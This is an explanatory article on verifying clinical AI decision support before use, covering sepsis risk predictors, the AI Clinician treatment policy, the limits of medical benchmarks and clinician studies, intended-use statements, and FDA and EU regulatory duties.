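# Checking AI Decision Support Before Clinical Use: Verification and Clinician Oversight

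## Decision support, learned treatment policies and the checks before use

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician a prediction, warning or recommendation about a particular patient. Older systems apply rules written by people, such as an alert when two prescribed drugs interact. Many newer ones are built with machine learning, in which an algorithm searches past patient records, or a large body of text, for patterns that link what a clinician can observe to what the software should output. People didn't write the resulting rule and often can't read it, so a hospital has to judge the system by testing what it does rather than by inspecting its code. Much of this testing can happen before the output influences anyone's care, and the right tests depend on what the system produces.

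### Predictors, treatment policies and language models

A risk predictor estimates how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health-records company Epic Systems supplies to hospitals. It computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes, and a score above a threshold triggers an alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested that version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. When the model misses a case, staff who rely on the alert may start treatment late. A false alarm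 can lead to unnecessary treatment, and staff learn to ignore alerts after many false alarms.

A treatment policy is a rule that maps a patient's current condition to a treatment. It can look like a predictor. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, separates tools that forecast how much fluid a patient will need, or whether the circulation will respond to it, from tools that learn a sequence of fluid decisions. The second kind is harder to check because there is no recorded outcome for a recommended dose that the patient never received, whereas anyone can compare a forecast with what then happened.

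An error in a treatment policy can reach the patient as a wrong dose if the clinician follows it, and there is evidence that clinicians do so at least partly. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe two drugs for written patient cases. Doctors who saw a computer's suggested doses prescribed fluid at rates that differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those chosen by doctors who saw no suggestion for the same patients. Adding a simple explanation made no substantial difference. The experiment measured influence on prescriptions, not harm to patients, but it does show that a doctor's final say is an imperfect safeguard against a policy's errors.

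Language models that advise clinicians answer in prose that may mix diagnosis, tests and treatment. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, put real requests for specialist advice to a range of such systems and had specialists rate the possible actions. Following the worst system's advice could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, and they are hard to catch because nothing on the screen looks wrong. The clinician can also introduce the error. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested cases in which the clinician's own reasoning contained a harmful next step. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, a model that OpenAI has since replaced, repeated 25.9% of the steps in the deadliest category. A doctor who asks for a second opinion may therefore get their own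 mistake repeated instead of an independent check.

### Sepsis, fluids and vasopressors

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's out-of-control response to an infection. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, another 2026 review, cites an estimate of 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths worldwide in 2021. Blood pressure often falls, and the organs then get too little blood. Besides antibiotics, clinicians mainly use intravenous fluids, which add volume to the circulation, and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little of either leaves the organs short of blood, while excess fluid collects in the tissues and can damage organs.

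How to balance fluids and vasopressors in sepsis is unsettled. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours when the organs are short of blood, and vasopressors if low blood pressure persists after fluids. The panel rated the evidence for the first suggestion as low certainty and for the second as very low. If blood flow is still poor after the initial fluid, the guidelines accept either a liberal or a restrictive approach to giving more. Two large trials, CLOVERS and CLASSIC, found no significant difference in deaths between restrictive and comparison strategies, according to the 2026 review *Sepsis*. Sepsis is therefore an attractive target for a learned policy, since practice varies and might improve, but there is no agreed correct dose to check the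 policy's answers against.

### How the AI Clinician works

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built it at Imperial College London with partners in the United States and described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Other researchers have since analysed its hazards, rebuilt the policy and reviewed its recommendations with clinicians, so this one system can illustrate most of the checks.

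The data came from MIMIC-III, a research database described in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016). It covers 38,597 adults treated in intensive care at one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, between 2001 and 2012. It holds roughly hourly vital signs, laboratory results, drug infusions, clinical notes and dates of death, including many deaths after discharge. To protect privacy, its makers removed identifiers such as names and shifted each patient's dates by a random amount into the 22nd century, which hides the calendar year but preserves the time between events within a stay. Komorowski's team selected 17,083 admissions that met the standard definition of sepsis, and used 80% of them to build the policy and 20% to choose between versions of it.

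They then cut up to 72 hours of each patient's record, around the onset of sepsis, into 4-hour blocks. For each block they computed 48 variables, including age, blood pressure, blood test results and fluid balance. Four hours is a long interval for drugs that can change blood pressure within half an hour. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues conceded that the interval was "quite coarse" and called it a first compromise between the data available and the ability to follow sudden changes.

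A clustering algorithm then sorted all the blocks into 750 groups of similar measurements, a simplification on which everything else depends. Each group became a *state*, the model's description of a patient's condition. Two more states mark the end of the record, one for survival and one for death. The model does not distinguish between patients in the same group, whatever differences a doctor at the bedside might notice.

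An *action* is a treatment choice for one block. The team divided fluid into five levels (none and four ranges of increasing volume) and did the same for vasopressors, which gives 25 combinations. The choices exclude antibiotics, surgery and ventilation, and this restriction can distort what an algorithm learns. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy trained only to decide whether to put a patient on a breathing tube. It recommended the tube noticeably more often than clinicians used it, because the tube was the only treatment available for patients it identified as needing more care. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the options.

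The team used the records to count how often patients who received a given action in a given state moved to each other state in the next block. If 200 patients in one state had received the same action and 50 of them had moved to state 31, the estimated probability of that move would be 0.25. The team left out moves it had seen fewer than five times. The states, actions and probabilities, together with a *reward*, make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the patient got there. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) point out in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that a policy that ignores the past in this way could recommend abrupt changes in vasopressor dose, against usual practice.

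The reward is the number the algorithm tries to maximize. Here it was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The team chose not to reward good blood pressure along the way because earlier trials had shown that treatments which improve such measurements can worsen survival. Rewarding survival alone also has a drawback. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, argue that for some frail patients sepsis is the natural end of life, and that records which treat it as always reversible lead models to recommend ever more intensive treatment. Komorowski was also the AI Clinician's first author.

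With these pieces in place the best action in every state is a matter of calculation. The *value* of a state is the total reward that a patient in it can expect, and under the best policy it satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

where $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, $R(s')$ is the reward on arrival, and $\gamma$ is a discount of 0.99 per block that makes late rewards count slightly less. The algorithm starts with a random choice of action for each state, works out the values that follow, switches every state to whichever action now looks best, and repeats until nothing changes. The list of 750 choices that remains is the learned policy.

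### The vocabulary of learning from records

The *behaviour policy* is the pattern of treatment that clinicians followed in the data, given as how often they chose each of the 25 treatment combinations in each state. A *trajectory* is one patient's sequence of states, treatments and final outcome. A computer can use the estimated probabilities to generate artificial trajectories, or *roll-outs*, by drawing one move after another. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues reported 2.5 million roll-outs under the clinicians' treatment pattern, with a simulated mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. The model therefore reproduces usual care well on average. This is weaker support for its predictions about doses clinicians seldom gave, which matter because the same reply reports that in 237 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action no more than 5%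 of the time.

*Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from recorded decisions and outcomes, without trying anything on new patients. The algorithm therefore cannot test a bad idea and correct itself, as a program learning a game can. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Those patients nearly always received aggressive treatment and often died anyway, so aggressive treatment looked bad in the data, and there were almost no untreated patients to show that the alternative was worse.

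*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how patients would have fared under a new policy, using records of care given under a different one. The 2018 paper's central claim is such an estimate. The team tested the policy on a separate set of 79,073 admissions from 128 US hospitals, where they had to use deaths in hospital in place of deaths within 90 days. The median estimated value was 56.9 for the clinicians' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. The team concluded that the value of the AI Clinician's choices was "on average reliably higher", and reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones.

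If survival scores 100 and death −100, an average of 84.5 corresponds to about 8 deaths per 100 patients, or fewer once discounting is included. In the test hospitals, about 16 in 100 patients died. Read literally, the estimate implies that better dosing of two familiar treatments would at least halve mortality, in a disease where trials comparing fluid strategies have found no significant difference. That could be true, but an error in the data or the method seems at least as likely, and we cannot tell which from the estimate alone.

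The original paper called for prospective trials, and the 2019 reply described the system as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) reported that clinicians who reviewed a rebuilt version patient by patient found medically implausible recommendations.

### The order of the checks

The checks below are ordered roughly from those that need only documents and old records to those that involve patients. Here, "hazard" means a situation in which following or missing a recommendation could harm a patient.

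| Check | Question | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and hazards | Who will use the output, for which patients, and how could it hurt them? | All systems |
| Data | Do the records show what happened to patients and what clinicians knew at the time? | Predictors and treatment policies; for language models, the test cases and the patient information they receive |
| Estimated benefit | Is the output likely to be better than current practice? | Treatment policies, through off-policy evaluation; accuracy on new patients for predictors and expert-scored cases for language models take its place |
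| Clinician review | Do individual recommendations make medical sense? | Mainly treatment policies and language models; for predictors, a look at missed cases and false alarms |
| Exhaustive checking | Over every path through the model, how probable is a stated bad event? | Treatment policies with a finite model of states and actions |
| Silent trial | Does the system work on this hospital's live data while clinicians cannot see the output? | All systems that can run on live records |
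| Tests with clinicians | Do clinicians decide better with the output, and do they reject it when it is wrong? | All systems |
| Limited first use | What happens to patients, and can the hospital stop in time? | All systems |

The checks are ordered partly by cost and risk, and partly by logic. Reviewers who have a list of hazards know which recommendations to look for. If the data check finds a serious mistake, the estimate of benefit has to be redone. Exhaustive checking computes a probability exactly, whereas roll-outs only sample it. The result is exact for the model, but no more accurate for patients than the counts behind the model. In practice, the work also returns to earlier checks, because a strange recommendation that a clinician spots in review often comes from the data.

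A silent trial can yield less for a treatment policy than for a predictor. A hospital can compare a predictor's scores with what happened to its own patients. For a treatment policy, it can check that the inputs arrive correctly and measure how often the recommended dose differs from the one given, but it cannot determine whether the recommended dose would have helped.

A good result at one stage also doesn't guarantee a good result at a later one. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a newer system that recommends fluids and vasopressors. On the records of 6,928 patients, the estimated value of its recommendations was significantly higher than that of the clinicians' own decisions. The advantage disappeared among patients with a wide range of viable treatments, arguably those for whom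 a doctor would most want advice. The team then gave difficult written cases to 228 critical care physicians. Among physicians who saw a single recommended treatment, 56.3% of decisions were optimal as judged by an expert panel, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation. They often improved on a poor recommendation by choosing a neighbouring dose. Physicians without advice reached 47.1%, which was not significantly different from the 56.3% reached with a single recommendation. The patient records alone could not have shown that doctors would correct bad advice in this way, or that the net gain over no advice would remain uncertain.

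Developers can bring the results together in a safety case, which Habli and colleagues describe as a reasoned argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate as intended in a defined environment. To write one, developers must state assumptions that would otherwise stay implicit, such as that every fluid loss appears in the electronic record. Some losses, such as sweat, are not recorded, so a policy that relies on the record could recommend more fluid for a patient who clinicians can see already has too much. Habli and colleagues also argue that a safety case written only before deployment is not enough for such systems, because clinical practice changes and the software itself alters the setting in which it operates.

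## What benchmark scores leave out

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of cases with a rule for scoring a system's output on each one, so anyone can compare two systems by running both on the same cases. But a hospital needs to know what will happen to its own patients when its own staff use the system. A good score helps predict this only if the benchmark resembles the hospital in the ways that matter, and often it doesn't.

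### What the scores measure

For a risk predictor, the test cases are usually patient records that the developers held back from training. The most common score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the system ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't depend on where a hospital sets its alert threshold, so it is convenient for comparing models but doesn't show how many false alarms a ward would get.

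The oldest medical tests for language models are multiple-choice questions from licensing exams, such as the widely used MedQA set. Strong models now score close to the maximum on them. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four leading 2025 models on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. They scored between 95.6% and 97.2%, and no two differed significantly.

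HealthBench instead uses open-ended health conversations and awards points for each answer that meets criteria on a written list. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a free version that anyone can run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores for the original test and three variants. The scores below are out of 100 and adjusted for answer length.

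| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional (clinicians' uses) | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult conversations) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (criteria that at least two physicians validated) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so on the original HealthBench OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and gives shorter answers a matching bonus. This length adjustment is reasonable, since clinicians don't want padding, but it changes which model ranks higher. GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 before the adjustment and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9, but Astra is ahead after it. OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores 19 days after publication because it had set up the test wrongly.

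Scores on these tests have improved. In earlier figures from OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 32.0 on HealthBench and 0.0 on the Hard version. Astra scores 34.2 on the Hard version without the length adjustment. OpenAI now considers the original HealthBench close to a "noise ceiling", where differences between top models mean little, and recommends the Professional version. It reports that gains on that version have predicted gains on its other, unpublished tests much better. This is evidence that the test measures something general, though OpenAI compared it with other tests and not with results in patients.

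### Different patients

The cases in a benchmark come from particular hospitals. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) tested a sepsis predictor on patients from a different hospital. The predictor is a neural network that estimates, every hour, the risk that sepsis will begin within the next six hours. The researchers trained it on MIMIC-IV, a successor to the database used to develop the AI Clinician, and ran it without retraining on BerlinICU, a set of 40,132 intensive care stays at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Its AUROC was 0.84 on MIMIC-IV patients held back from training and 0.67 on the Berlin patients.

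With the threshold set for a sensitivity of 80%, the network raised 0.25 alarms an hour for each MIMIC-IV patient without sepsis and 0.55 an hour, or about 13 a day, for each such patient in Berlin. Muting a patient's alarms for four hours after each one cut the Berlin rate to about three a day, more than twice the MIMIC-IV rate with the same muting. The researchers considered such rates plausible for intensive care but did not know whether staff would accept them.

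The ranking of models also didn't fully hold in Berlin. The network consistently beat logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, on the home data, but in Berlin logistic regression matched or beat the network at some prediction horizons. A hospital that had chosen the network because of its score on the home data might have gained nothing from the extra complexity.

The study could not isolate a cause. The patients differed, with 43% receiving vasopressors in Berlin and 13% in MIMIC-IV. The network also used missing measurements as a clue, and which tests clinicians order depends on local habit. Geographic distance alone is a poor explanation, because in the group's earlier work the AUROC of models trained on MIMIC-IV fell by 0.10 on another American database and by 0.07 and 0.09 on two European ones.

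Some of the drop came from the scoring method. The evaluation stops at onset for patients with sepsis, but patients without sepsis have no onset time. If the evaluator follows them until discharge, their records include many hours in which they are nearly well and easy to classify as low risk. The researchers repeated the evaluation with each comparison patient's record cut off at a time matched to a sepsis patient's onset. The AUROC on the home data fell by 0.06 while the Berlin figure barely changed, so the gap shrank from 0.17 to 0.11. Both gaps are valid, but the researchers prefer the unmatched version because a hospital would also run the system until discharge.

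They also compared three ways of turning hourly predictions into one score:

- **Continuous evaluation** counts every hourly prediction, and it produced the 0.67.
- **Peak-score evaluation** keeps only the highest risk estimate from each stay. It gave a similar result in Berlin, but matching raised it by 0.08. Without matching, the comparison patients tended to have longer records, and a longer record has more chances of a high estimate by accident.
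- **Fixed-horizon evaluation** takes a single prediction six hours before onset. It gave 0.61, and it answers a question that nobody at the bedside can ask, since they don't know when onset will be.

A supplier could therefore quote an AUROC near 0.75 and a critic 0.61 for the same network on the same patients, and both calculations would be correct. The scoring method also affects the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Peak scoring gives the share of patients with at least one alarm who develop sepsis at some point in the stay. A nurse responding to an alarm needs the probability that the patient will develop sepsis within the next few hours, which can be much lower.

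### A proxy for the outcome

The Berlin comparison also used somewhat different definitions of sepsis for the two databases. Researchers usually label sepsis from records by looking for worsening organ function around the time when clinicians suspected an infection. The standard sign of suspicion is antibiotics together with laboratory cultures. The Berlin study had no culture results, so it used at least three days of antibiotics as the sign instead. In MIMIC-IV, 26% of the patients labeled with sepsis had not received antibiotics for that long and probably would not have been labeled with sepsis in Berlin. Part of the drop in AUROC may therefore reflect the change in definition rather than a failure of the network.

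Under either definition, the label depends on what clinicians did. If nobody suspected an infection, the record shows no sepsis, and the benchmark counts a correct alarm as false. Early warning is most valuable for these patients, so the benchmark can penalize a predictor for its most useful alarms. It can also reward a predictor for detecting that doctors are already worried. The problem is worse for a treatment policy, because the outcome itself is only an estimate.

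Language model benchmarks score the text of an answer as a proxy for its effect on care. Stanford HAI's *MedArena* lets clinicians enter their own questions, see answers from two randomly chosen models and pick the one they prefer. The questions are realistic, but clinicians' preferences can't reveal errors they don't notice. On automated grading, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that models' apparent safety depended on whether the judge was a model from the same company or a human rater.

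### Tidy inputs

Exam questions provide the facts needed to answer them and include a correct option, but patients' records may not. Researchers have tested how much models rely on having both by altering exam questions and checking whether the models' answers change as they should.

One simple way to alter a benchmark question is to remove the correct answer. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A model that reasons through the question should reject the remaining options, whereas one that relies on familiar patterns will choose one of them. A clinician then checked that the replacement was the correct choice, and 68 of the questions entered the final test. Presumably one of the other options was still defensible in many of the rest, so without this check the test would have marked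 some good answers as wrong.

*When Confidence Fails* (2026) also removed the right answer and offered "insufficient information" as an option. The best model it tested, GPT-4o, chose it in only 38.2% of cases, and models with downloadable weights did substantially worse. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are better at this. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered 92 of 100 original MedQA questions correctly, and shuffling the options made no difference. The researchers then removed either the right answer or the necessary context, and told the model that one option might be that something was missing, a warning nobody would add on a real ward. The model still gave 18 confident wrong answers in one of these conditions and 20 in the other. The two studies used different prompts, so they give only a rough measure of the improvement,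 but failing in about one case in five is a lot for a model that scored 92% on the original questions.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, tested six leading models on six medical benchmarks and found that they often guessed correctly even after the researchers removed the image the question was about. A correct answer without the X-ray is not evidence that the model can read X-rays. The models also changed their answers after trivial changes to the prompt. *Context Matching is not Reasoning* found similar inconsistency, especially in smaller models, when questions broke the assumptions of the multiple-choice format. It also reported that extra reasoning could make the inconsistency worse.

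A model could do well on many of these tests by declining to answer whenever anything is missing. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) points out that a missing fact doesn't always prevent a decision, and uses clinical scoring systems to test whether models can tell when it does. One of these, CHADS₂, adds up risk factors for stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat, and a previous stroke alone is worth two points. Suppose a clinic treats everyone with two points or more. If a patient has had a stroke, it doesn't matter whether the record mentions diabetes, because another point can't change the decision. A system that asked about diabetes here would irritate a doctor, who might stop using it. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) approached the same problem by having people rate whether the deleted context was essential, helpful or irrelevant. Without such ratings, a high refusal rate is hard to interpret.

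Real clinical notes contain contradictions, copied errors and pages of irrelevant detail, so good performance on exam questions, even altered ones, may not carry over to them. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* cites a large study in which models made poor recommendations for real emergency room visits despite strong results on exams.

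### Averages and rare, severe errors

Most benchmarks report an average, in which many small successes can outweigh one disastrous error. Combining several tests into a single score makes this worse. The best published score on the *Healthcare & Medical Index* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, is 58, for Claude Opus 5.5. The index gives a quarter of its weight to medical knowledge and a tenth to avoiding made-up answers. The rest goes to office work, tool use, long documents and general reasoning. A model that lost 10 points on avoiding made-up answers but gained 4 on medical knowledge would keep the same overall score, though few hospitals would accept that exchange. Artificial Analysis advises that individual results may be more informative for a specific use.

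Reporting severe errors separately helps, as Wu and colleagues did in their study of specialist advice, but a small test can miss them altogether. If a system makes a severe error with probability $p$ on each case, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

as the largest error rate that a clean result leaves plausible. A hundred cases without a severe error are therefore compatible with a true rate of 3%. For a hospital that puts 1,000 questions a week to the system, that would be 30 severe errors a week. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 cases with no severe error, and the cases have to resemble those the hospital will see.

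Small differences in wording can also determine whether an error appears. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with members of the public in which two users sent a language model very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. The model correctly told one user to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. A benchmark with only the first wording would have missed the error.

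### No human user

That experiment mainly tested how well ordinary people could draw out a model's medical knowledge. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. Each group supplied 600 responses.

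When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in under 44.2%. People without a language model chose the right action about as often as those using one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

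The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, apparently because users had left out necessary details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user began with incomplete information, and in only seven of those did the user add more later. Users also failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The share was only slightly higher, at 38.7%, among the conditions that users finally listed.

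Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted this. They selected 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions and found that models sometimes scored above 80% where users had scored below 20%. They then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated users did better than the real ones, choosing the right action in 57.3% of cases. Their results were also far more uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten attempts were right or all ten were wrong. For naming conditions, the simulated results had no relationship with the human ones. This is a problem for developers, who would like to use simulated patients because they are fast and cost little.

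The study tested members of the public, not clinicians. A doctor knows which symptoms to report and is more likely to recognize a bad suggestion, so there is no reason to expect a loss of the same size in a hospital, and there might be a gain. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians did better than the recommendations they saw. But Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than physicians without one, and worse than the model alone. The three models are also old, and a newer one may ask better questions. Software for clinicians still needs to be tested together with its users, because a score for the software alone can overestimate or underestimate how well they will perform together.

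### Which decisions a score can support

Researchers found nearly all of these problems with benchmarks or altered versions of them, which is a good argument for keeping benchmarks. The Berlin researchers discovered the extra alarms without exposing any patients to the system. Bean and colleagues needed 1,298 people and about eight weeks for their study, and would have to repeat it for each new model. A developer, by contrast, can rerun a fixed set of questions after every update. Test cases are also becoming more like clinical practice. MedArena uses clinicians' own questions, and Wu and colleagues used real requests for specialist advice.

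The safest use of a benchmark score is to reject a system. A model that can't recommend the right action when given all the facts is unlikely to do so with only half of them. But a low score justifies rejection only if the test measures what the system will have to do. It would be unfair, for example, to reject an hourly sepsis alarm for its fixed-horizon score, or a language model for failing a question with no defensible answer.

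Scores can also help a hospital choose which systems to test further, provided that all the candidates are scored on the same cases. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that three general-purpose models outperformed two specialized products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, in a comparison by researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. A hospital about to pay for a specialized tool should want to know whether a general one does as well. The general models' lead may be partly an artefact, since they learn from public text that includes medical exams, and OpenAI created HealthBench, a benchmark used to score its own models. A hospital can reduce the first problem by writing new cases and keeping them private. It can use those cases again when a supplier updates the system, and a sudden fall in the score is a reason to hold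 the update back.

None of this is enough to let a system influence care. The Berlin network's AUROC of 0.84 on its home data would have justified the modest effort of running it on the Charité's old records. The AUROC of 0.67 and the doubled alarm rate on those records would then have justified retraining the network on local data, or dropping it, before anyone connected it to a live ward.

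## Defining the intended use, the legal duties and the hazards

The Berlin network's doubled alarm rate is a serious fault in a bedside alarm, but it would matter much less if a pharmacist used the same risk scores once a day to decide whose drug chart to review first. The people responsible for a system therefore have to write down what it is for before they choose any tests. This intended-use statement also largely determines which laws apply, and it is the starting point for working out how the system could harm someone.

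### Writing an intended-use statement

A useful statement names the patients, the person who will see the output, the decision it should inform and when it arrives. It also describes what happens if that person ignores the output or if it never appears. "Helps clinicians manage sepsis" leaves almost all of this open. For a system like the AI Clinician, a hospital could write:

> The system is for adults in intensive care who meet the standard definition of sepsis and have no agreed limits on their treatment. It is not for patients who need their blood pressure kept unusually high or low for another reason, such as some patients with a brain haemorrhage. Every four hours it shows the intensive care doctor recommended ranges for intravenous fluid and vasopressors, with the measurements it used. The doctor decides whether to change the orders. If the doctor ignores the recommendation, or none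 appears, staff continue the unit's usual sepsis care.

Testers use the description of the patients to choose whose records to include. This description excludes people with limits on their treatment because a doctor may rightly leave a dying patient's low blood pressure untreated, which would count as a mistake in a test. If the emergency department later wants to use the system, the hospital needs a new statement of intended use and new tests, since patients there arrive with far fewer measurements.

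Naming the user takes thought because a tool can affect staff who don't see its output. Habli and colleagues note that in sepsis care doctors set the general plan while nurses make the minute-by-minute changes. A recommended vasopressor range for the next four hours therefore affects the nurse who adjusts the pump, even if only the doctor sees it. Testing with doctors alone could miss a misunderstanding between doctor and nurse.

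The statement should also specify how the doctor should use the advice. Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a doctor who works out the dose independently gains little from the system, but one who simply accepts its dose isn't much of a safeguard. As a compromise, the doctor could enter a dose before seeing the recommendation and reconsider only if the two differ greatly. This takes time, but it gives testers something definite to measure.

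The timing of a decision limits the data the system can use, since a blood result that arrives at noon can't inform a decision at ten. The seriousness of a failure depends on what happens without the output. If a dosing system shows nothing, staff carry on with usual care, which should do little harm as long as they haven't come to depend on the system. But if a hospital introduces a sepsis alarm and stops asking nurses to screen patients by hand, there may be nobody looking for sepsis when the alarm misses a case. A sensitivity of 60% might be acceptable for an alarm that supplements screening by nurses but far too low for one that replaces it.

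### How intended use determines the legal duties

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support for health professionals, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
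- It works from medical information about the patient, such as a single laboratory result, or from general medical information, such as a guideline.
- It offers recommendations to a professional without directing the decision.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on it.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that makers state the software's intended use, users and patients, list the inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The software should also point out each patient's missing or unexpected data.

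Two of the FDA's examples are close to sepsis care. Software that uses a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry to suggest several suitable intravenous fluids can fall outside the device rules, but software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is a device. A system like the AI Clinician would almost certainly be a device too, because it recommends a specific dose and a doctor treating falling blood pressure has little time to examine the reasons. It also uses repeated vital signs, and the FDA treats hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern when software uses them to detect that a patient is getting worse.

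The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and discussed the changes in March at a public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The agency now considers urgency only when assessing whether clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's advice. It also doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when software gives a single recommendation, provided only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In one FDA example, this policy covers software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not the same software predicting an event within the next 24 hours, because the clinician wouldn't have time to consider the basis for the prediction. Officials added that some 24-hour predictions might still qualify, and that use in intensive care doesn't by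 itself determine whether software qualifies. A language model can also qualify if the clinician can adequately review the basis for its advice.

A maker therefore has some reason to describe its product as less urgent or less directive than it will be, and a hospital should compare the description with how its staff will use the product. The guidance is not binding, and the rules for language models are still developing. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on regulating devices that use generative AI. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency plans to draft guidance on these devices over the coming year.

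The main duties in the European Union's AI Act concern high-risk systems. Decision support software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an assessment by an outside body. European device law requires such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Under the AI Act, the maker will have to manage risks, check the training data, keep technical documentation, design for human oversight and test accuracy. The hospital will have to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it.

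These duties don't apply yet, although the device rules do. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It gives 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients. Lawmakers postponed both dates partly because the technical standards were late, and most of the standards are still unfinished.

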